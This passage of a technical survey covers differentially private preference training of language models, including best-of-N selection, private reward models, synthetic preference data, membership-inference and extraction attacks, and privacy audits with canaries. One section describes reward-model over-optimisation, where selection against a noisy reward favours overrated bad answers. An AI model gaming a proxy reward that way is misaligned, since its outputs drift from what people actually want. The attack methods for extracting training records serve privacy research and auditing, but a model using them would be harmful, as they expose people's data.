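Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF, which protects all the labels of one annotator, with generated text. They froze a small language model except for its last layer, which they trained as a private reward model. They then trained the policy against this reward model using PPO with LoRA. Label privacy treats the prompts as public, so the PPO stage is post-processing and adds no privacy loss. Cho and Sun's design is the same, except that it protects a different unit and uses best-of-N instead of PPO.

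The experiment on summarizing Reddit posts used data from 1,800 users with 50 records each. GPT-4 compared the new policy's summaries with those of the fine-tuned model that PPO started from. With Gemma-2-2B, the new policy won 39% of the comparisons at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8. At ε = 3, every private method tested won less than half.

PPO made the model worse at ε = 3 but worked at ε = 8, which is a loose privacy budget. Zhang and colleagues list a single set of PPO settings for this model, so noise in the reward model probably caused the decline. Their measure of that noise fell from 0.46 at ε = 3 to 0.19 at ε = 8.

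According to Zhang and colleagues, AUP-RLHF needs less noise than ordinary user-level DP-SGD at the same ε and number of records per user. Their figures include one exception, at ε = 1 with 50 records per user, where the noise is 2.43 for AUP-RLHF and 2.40 for the ordinary method. At ε = 3, AUP-RLHF needs clearly less noise, 0.46 compared with 1.18.

In their second experiment, on positive film reviews, they trained each policy against its own private reward model but scored it with a separate sentiment classifier. They plotted this score against the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. This design is useful because the plot can show where further optimisation stops helping. AUP-RLHF scored higher than the other private methods at equal divergence, and all of them did better at ε = 8 than at ε = 3.

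### What selection does to a noisy reward model

Best-of-N limits the harm from a noisy reward model in a way that PPO does not, because it chooses only among answers sampled from the reference policy. If the private reward model's scores were unrelated to quality, best-of-N would return answers that were, on average, as good as the reference policy's.

The distance that best-of-N moves the policy has a simple limit. For an answer a, let u be the share of reference answers that the reward model scores lower than a. Any of the N draws can produce a, and the other N − 1 must score lower, so best-of-N multiplies the answer's reference probability by N · u^(N−1). For the selected answer, the average of log u is −1/N. The KL divergence from the reference policy is therefore

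log N + (N − 1) · E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula gives an upper limit on the KL divergence, because ties between answers can only reduce it. At N = 32 the limit is 2.5 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The formula assumes that all candidates come from one policy, but Cho and Sun drew half of theirs at a low sampling temperature and half at a higher one.

The limit doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model, so a useless reward model moves the policy as far as a perfect one, and the KL-regularised value subtracts the same penalty of 2.5/η in both cases.

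The table shows how much selection raises the average true reward in a simple model. The candidates' true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the private reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the private reward is higher for the better of two answers 59.4% of the time, its correlation with the true reward is 0.29. The last column is for a different reward model, which ranks ordinary answers perfectly but gives the highest scores to a rare kind of bad answer. These bad answers make up 1% of the reference policy's output and have a true reward of −3.

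| N | KL limit | Perfect ranking | 59.4% accuracy | Perfect except for 1% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 0.42 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.52 | 1.06 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 2.07 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 0.68 | −0.19 |

With bell-shaped noise, selection keeps helping as N grows, but less than the private scores suggest. At N = 32, the selected answer's private score is 2.07 of the score's standard deviations above average, but its true reward is only 0.60 above average, because the answer was selected partly due to noise that raised its score. It would beat a random reference answer about 67% of the time.

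The 59.4% figure may understate the reward model's accuracy, because people's recorded choices also contain mistakes. If people chose the better answer 75% of the time and their mistakes were independent of the reward model's, 59.4% agreement would correspond to about 69% accuracy, and the gain at N = 32 would roughly double.

The best N depends on the KL penalty. At η = 1, the gain from the reward model with 59.4% accuracy is smaller than the penalty at every N in the table. Even at N = 2, the gain is 0.16 and the penalty is 0.19. At η = 5, the gain exceeds the penalty, and the best N is between 4 and 8.

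The last column shows over-optimisation. A pool of 8 candidates contains at least one of the bad answers 8% of the time, and a pool of 64 contains at least one 47% of the time. Beyond a certain N, adding candidates mostly turns up answers that the reward model overrates.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised answers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and could then fall. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. The smaller models' errors came from limited size and data rather than privacy noise, but privacy noise also makes a reward model less accurate, so it probably makes the fall begin earlier in optimisation.

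A larger N also amplifies the effect of any systematic bias that the privacy noise introduces into the reward model. If the noise makes the reward model score long answers too highly, sampling more candidates will make the selected answers longer.

Several remedies use only the private reward model and public data, so they add no privacy loss. The simplest is to keep N small and choose it using public comparisons. Another is to sample one of the N candidates with probability proportional to exp(η × reward) instead of always taking the one with the highest reward. As N grows, the resulting policy approaches the KL-regularised policy, so adding candidates does not keep moving it away from the reference.

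In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proposed a more cautious rule. They ignore candidates that score below a threshold and weight the rest by how far they exceed it. The weight grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially, which limits the damage from a badly overrated answer. They proved that, unlike best-of-N, their method doesn't get worse as the number of candidates grows.

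Averaging several reward models also reduces noise, but training each of them on the same private records uses more of the privacy budget.

### Private preferences over public text

In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) tested the spend-once design on generated text, protecting whole records. Their method, DPPrefSyn, uses a private reward model to build a synthetic preference dataset, which a developer can use with any training method.

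1. A public text encoder turns each prompt and answer into a vector, and DPPrefSyn takes the difference between the vectors of the preferred and the rejected answer.
2. A private form of principal component analysis reduces these differences from about 1,000 numbers to 20.
3. A private clustering algorithm sorts the records into five groups with similar tastes.
4. DP-SGD trains one linear reward model per group. Each record belongs to only one group, so this step uses the budget of a single model.
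5. A public language model writes five answers to each public prompt. The reward model of a randomly chosen group picks the best and the worst, and DPPrefSyn discards the pair if their scores are too close.

In Cho and Sun's design, DP-SGD adds noise to 2,048 weights. The first reduction addresses this problem by using a head with 20 weights, which receives far less noise in total, but finding the 20 directions uses some of the privacy budget.

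Gao and Yang fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the best synthetic answers and then applied DPO to the synthetic pairs. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the same model on the real records with DP-SGD. GPT-4o judged how often each model's answer beat the human-preferred answer in the test set.

| Dataset and method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH, real records | 35.0% | 37.0% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
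| Anthropic-HH, DPPrefSyn | 55.1% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| Reddit summaries, real records | 59.7% | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.5% |
| Reddit summaries, DPPrefSyn | 67.5% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 72.2% |

DPPrefSyn at ε = 0.5 beat non-private training on the real records. Its synthetic answers came from LLaMA-7B-chat, and training Pythia to copy them improved it a great deal, whereas privacy can't explain the gain. On Anthropic-HH at ε = 0.5, fine-tuning on the synthetic answers alone gave 54.9%, and the DPO stage added only 0.2 points. On Reddit summaries, the DPO stage added 5.6 points, so the synthetic comparisons mattered more there.

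DPPrefSyn's performance depends heavily on which public model generates the answers. On OpenAssistant, a set of assistant conversations, Qwen-3-4B was trained with a privacy budget of ε = 4. DPPrefSyn won 86.5% of comparisons with answers from Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, but 51.7% with answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is below the 54.9% for private training on the real records. Removing the privacy noise changed both DPPrefSyn results by less than one percentage point.

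Gao and Yang report that DPPrefSyn still outperformed the other methods in controlled tests where all methods used the same prompts or the same generator. One could measure what the private preferences contribute by labeling two of the five answers best and worst at random and training on those pairs.

The experiment also contrasts with the poor results for private DPO elsewhere. On Reddit summaries at ε = 0.5, private training on the real records reached 21.2% after fine-tuning and 59.7% after DPO. DPO with DP-SGD can therefore learn a lot in some settings, even with a small privacy budget, and the 52% that Cho and Sun measured does not represent its performance in general.

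For PPO, Gao and Yang used the average of the five private reward models as the reward. On OpenAssistant at ε = 4, this raised Pythia's win rate from 9.3% after fine-tuning to 10.1%, while DPO raised it to 11.9%. The PPO gain is only a little larger than the standard deviation between seeds, about 0.6 points. Still, PPO with the averaged reward did not lower the win rate, whereas AUP-RLHF did at ε = 3.

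### Results that carry less weight

Chen and colleagues ran the broadest set of experiments, with three language models, three private optimisers, and both DPO and PPO. A public reward model scored the answers to 300 prompts. For LLaMA-8B with DPO and their preferred optimiser, the average score was 1.60 at ε = 0, 1.49 at ε = 1, 1.70 at ε = 2 and 1.88 at ε = 3. It stayed flat at higher ε. They recommend budgets between 2 and 5.

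The drop at ε = 1 appears to be another case of private training making a model worse, but it is unclear what ε = 0 means. Chen and colleagues describe that setting as purely random updates, which would ruin a language model, yet its score is higher than at ε = 1. The score at ε = 3 is also slightly higher than the non-private score, and the results have no error bars.

The figures for a third model, DeepSeek-7B, are less credible because DPO's score exceeds PPO's by either 0.0250 or 0.0254 in all 24 combinations of optimiser and budget. Separately trained models would not differ by the same amount to three decimal places every time, so these scores can't be treated as independent measurements. The algorithm as described also clips the average gradient of a batch instead of each record's gradient, so neither the stated privacy nor the stated quality is a sound basis for choosing a budget.

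Newer work is extending private alignment beyond pairwise choices. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) adapts it to the World Values Survey, in which people answer on ordered scales and the training signal is a group's preference. The protected unit must be chosen with particular care in that setting, because a guarantee for one respondent still lets the model learn what the respondent's group believes.

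## Attacks and audits on preference-trained models

Researchers measure how much a trained model reveals about its training records by attacking it and counting how often the attacks succeed. Accuracy and win rates don't measure this.

### Membership inference and extraction

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and guesses whether it was in the training data. A correct guess can do harm even though the attacker learns no new text. For example, if all the records came from one clinic's patient portal, membership reveals that the writer is a patient there. In extraction, the attacker has little or none of the record and tries to make the model produce the rest, such as a diagnosis.

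A membership attack scores each candidate record and flags those above a threshold as training records. The true-positive rate is the share of training records it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-training records it flags. Many papers report only the AUC, the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random non-training record. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

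The AUC may not reflect how useful an attack is. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 questions, of which 100 were in the training data. An attack with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% flags 90 training questions and 990 others, so most of its flags are wrong. An attack with rates of 10% and 0.1% flags only 10 training questions but about 10 others, so about half of its flags are right. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

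In these terms, the earlier limit on an attacker's guesses caps the true-positive rate at e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack can find at most about 0.27% of the training records. At ε = 8 and the same false-positive rate, the limit is above 100% and so places no restriction on the attack. When δ = 0, the definition also caps the AUC at e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 0.73 at ε = 1, the same ceiling as for an observer who starts at even odds.

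### Preference records in DPO and PPO policies

In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) attacked policies trained without differential privacy on pairs of Stack Exchange answers, where the answer with more votes counted as preferred. The attacker has the whole record and can see each answer's probability under the policy and under the model before preference training. For each answer, the attack divides the policy's probability by the earlier model's, then subtracts the less preferred answer's ratio from the preferred answer's.

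For Mistral-7B, the AUC was 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 after PPO. An AUC of 0.93 is possible only if ε is at least about 2.6. The PPO policy also earned a higher average reward, so its lower leakage did not come from learning less. On film reviews, where the preferred answer was the more positive one, the AUC for DPO fell to 0.56. The model learned that task within a fraction of one pass over the data and could do so with little memorisation of individual pairs.

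Feng and colleagues report no true-positive rates at low false-positive rates, so it is unclear how many DPO records an attacker could identify with confidence.

Extraction shows a similar difference. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) followed artificial Python programs through each stage of RLHF. Some contained invented file paths that included people's names. They counted a program as memorised if the model, given the beginning, wrote almost exactly the original continuation and a control model not trained on that program did not. The table gives the share that each model reproduced.

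| Where training used the programs | Ordinary code | File paths |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, followed by reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference learning, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The direct method was IPO, a relative of DPO. The first two rows come from a different model, Gemini Nano-1, so the comparison with IPO is not exact, and the difference for file paths is tiny. Still, the second row is consistent with how RLHF works. The reward model had clearly learned to tell preferred from rejected programs, but it gave the policy only one score per answer, which is too little information to convey much text.

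Text memorised earlier is much harder to remove. Of 319 programs that a model had memorised during fine-tuning, 43–47% were still memorised after reinforcement learning. Best-of-N leaves the reference policy unchanged, so all of them would stay memorised.

### Prompts that leak from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can expose training prompts even when the model is never shown a fixed answer to copy. Pappu and colleagues found that fewer than 0.5% of the prompts used in reinforcement learning were memorised after 70 passes. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used a looser attack that gave a model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's question and let it write the question. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on mathematical problems, reproduced some of its training questions word for word.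 PPO had raised the probability of generating some questions from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

Barbero and colleagues also compared text generated by OLMo 2, another open model, with its fine-tuning data. They estimate that string matching misses at least nine in ten of the cases found by comparing meaning. Comparing meaning suits a developer worried about competitors copying valuable training data, but it can overstate the risk to a person. It counts a maths question with changed answer options as a match, but a question about Parkinson's disease with a different age, job and region would not identify the engineer. They did not try to extract preference pairs. The attack also requires control over the formatting, which users of closed models normally lack.

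Training on a prompt can detectably change a model's behaviour even if the model never repeats the prompt. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to determine whether a maths problem had been used in training. (This is not the Liu team that wrote the RLHF survey.) Their attack samples several answers from both the trained model and the original, compares how often each is right, measures how far the answer probabilities have moved, and combines these signals with a small classifier.

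Across four models, the attack's AUC was 0.71 to 0.84, and its true-positive rate was 7–15% at a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%. With about 500 problems, a rate of 0.1% means no false positives, which is compatible with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%. Training ran for as many as 60 passes, and the attack did no better than chance early on. It worked best on problems the model was still learning to solve and barely worked on those it could already solve.

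The PPO results do not establish that a separate reward model gives enough protection without noise. Feng and colleagues attacked only the policy, but a developer may also want to publish the reward model, which learns from the records directly. Averages over ordinary records are also a poor guide to the risk for an unusual one such as the engineer's. Attacks also improve over time. On the models that Liu and colleagues tested, older methods reached AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.65, so an audit using only those methods would have missed most of the leakage.

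### Why hiding the label would not have been enough

The attacks on reinforcement learning recovered or detected prompts, which label privacy treats as public. Verifiable-reward training has no preference labels to protect. The code that Pappu and colleagues extracted also came from the text of the records, not from the preference labels.

DPO exposes the combination of text and label. Flipping some labels would hide only part of this combination, because DPO pushes the probabilities of a record's two answers apart whichever label the record receives. An attacker could ignore the direction of the gap and look for unusually large gaps, which would probably still reveal that the pair was in the training data.

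### What an audit can prove

A privacy audit uses an attack to test a claimed guarantee. The auditor plants artificial records, called canaries, in the training data and tries to detect them in the trained model. The attack's success rate gives a lower bound on privacy loss, while a proof gives an upper bound. If the attack succeeds more often than the claimed ε allows, the true ε must be larger, and either the proof or the code is wrong.

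Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, found such a contradiction in a program that trained a classifier of handwritten digits with a claimed ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models with one mislabelled digit in the data and 100,000 without it. Their attack detected the digit in 4.9% of the first group and wrongly reported it in 0.17% of the second. After allowing for chance, they concluded that ε was above 2.79. The code had corrected for batch size twice, which made the noise too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. Reward-model training also converts a sum of gradients to an average, so the same mistake is possible there.

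Training so many language models would be impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed how to audit with a single model. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, the auditor guesses the flips and may skip uncertain cases. If training is (ε, δ)-differentially private with negligible δ, the number of correct guesses is stochastically dominated by the number of heads from a coin that is flipped once per guess and lands heads with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

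If ε = 1, an auditor who makes 1,000 guesses would get at most 731 right on average, and would get 755 or more right less than 5% of the time. An auditor who got 755 right could reject the claim that ε = 1. With 600 right, the audit would establish only that ε is at least about 0.3.

A low audit result may mean that the model is private or that the audit was weak. Zhao and colleagues put 1,000 randomised canary slots into one DP-GRPO run with a proved ε of about 5, and their audit gave a lower limit of zero for ε. Each included canary entered fewer than two batches on average, and about 16% were expected to enter none. They state that the result gives no information about how tight their proof is, and that attacks and audits can't replace the proof.

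Audit results depend heavily on the choice of canaries. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that better canaries sometimes raised the measured lower limit for image classifiers several-fold. Canaries in the same run can also interfere with one another. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) reduces this interference by choosing canaries whose internal representations point in different directions. *UniAud* (2025) reports that one-run audits find much less when the auditor can't see inside the training process.

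### An audit of the spend-once design

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit of a policy derived from a private reward model. Cho and Sun tested the quality of their design but did not attack it.

1. A language model writes 1,000 artificial preference records. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, generate canaries at a high sampling temperature, which makes them unusual but still mostly readable, and they need no access to the private data. The backbone is public, so the auditor can compute every record's feature difference d beforehand and keep records whose differences are long and nearly at right angles. Gemma's 2,048 features leave room for 1,000 such directions.
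2. The auditor flips a coin for each record and adds the chosen ones to the raw data, before any stage of training.
3. The developer trains the reward head at ε = 1 with the code intended for the real model.
4. The auditor scores each canary by its reward gap ⟨θ, d⟩ and guesses that the highest-scoring ones were included.
5. The auditor then repeats the guesses using only the policy's answers, after 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 queries.

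The last step needs an indirect attack, because the canaries affect only which answer best-of-N picks from the reference policy's samples. Mitchell and colleagues face a similar problem with synthetic text, where a canary may shift many outputs slightly without appearing in any of them. They train a second model on the text and attack that model. For best-of-N, the auditor could train a new linear head to distinguish the selected answers from ordinary reference answers, and use its weights in place of θ.

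More queries should make this copy of the head more accurate, so the number of correct guesses may rise. But it should not reach 755, except by chance, because every answer is post-processing of the same private weights.

A rough calculation suggests that a correct pipeline would easily pass the audit. In Cho and Sun's setting at ε = 1, an included canary enters about two of the 1,000 batches. In units of the summed gradient, it pushes the weights at most 2C along its own direction, where the noise has a standard deviation of about 28C. Guesses based on the final weights would be right only about 51% of the time, which is too close to chance to detect with 1,000 canaries. If a batch-size mistake made the noise 64 times too small, the same calculation gives about 87%, far above the limit. The audit could therefore detect a serious bug, but it couldn't distinguish a true ε of 1 from 2.

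A failed audit would not locate the bug. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes locating it with grey-box tests, which check the parts of a program as well as its final output.

Reward scores would also miss anything the reference policy had memorised. To detect this memorisation, the auditor can prompt the policy with the beginning of each canary and check whether it completes included canaries more often than excluded ones. If it does, and the reference policy was never supposed to see the preference records, then those records have leaked into its training data.
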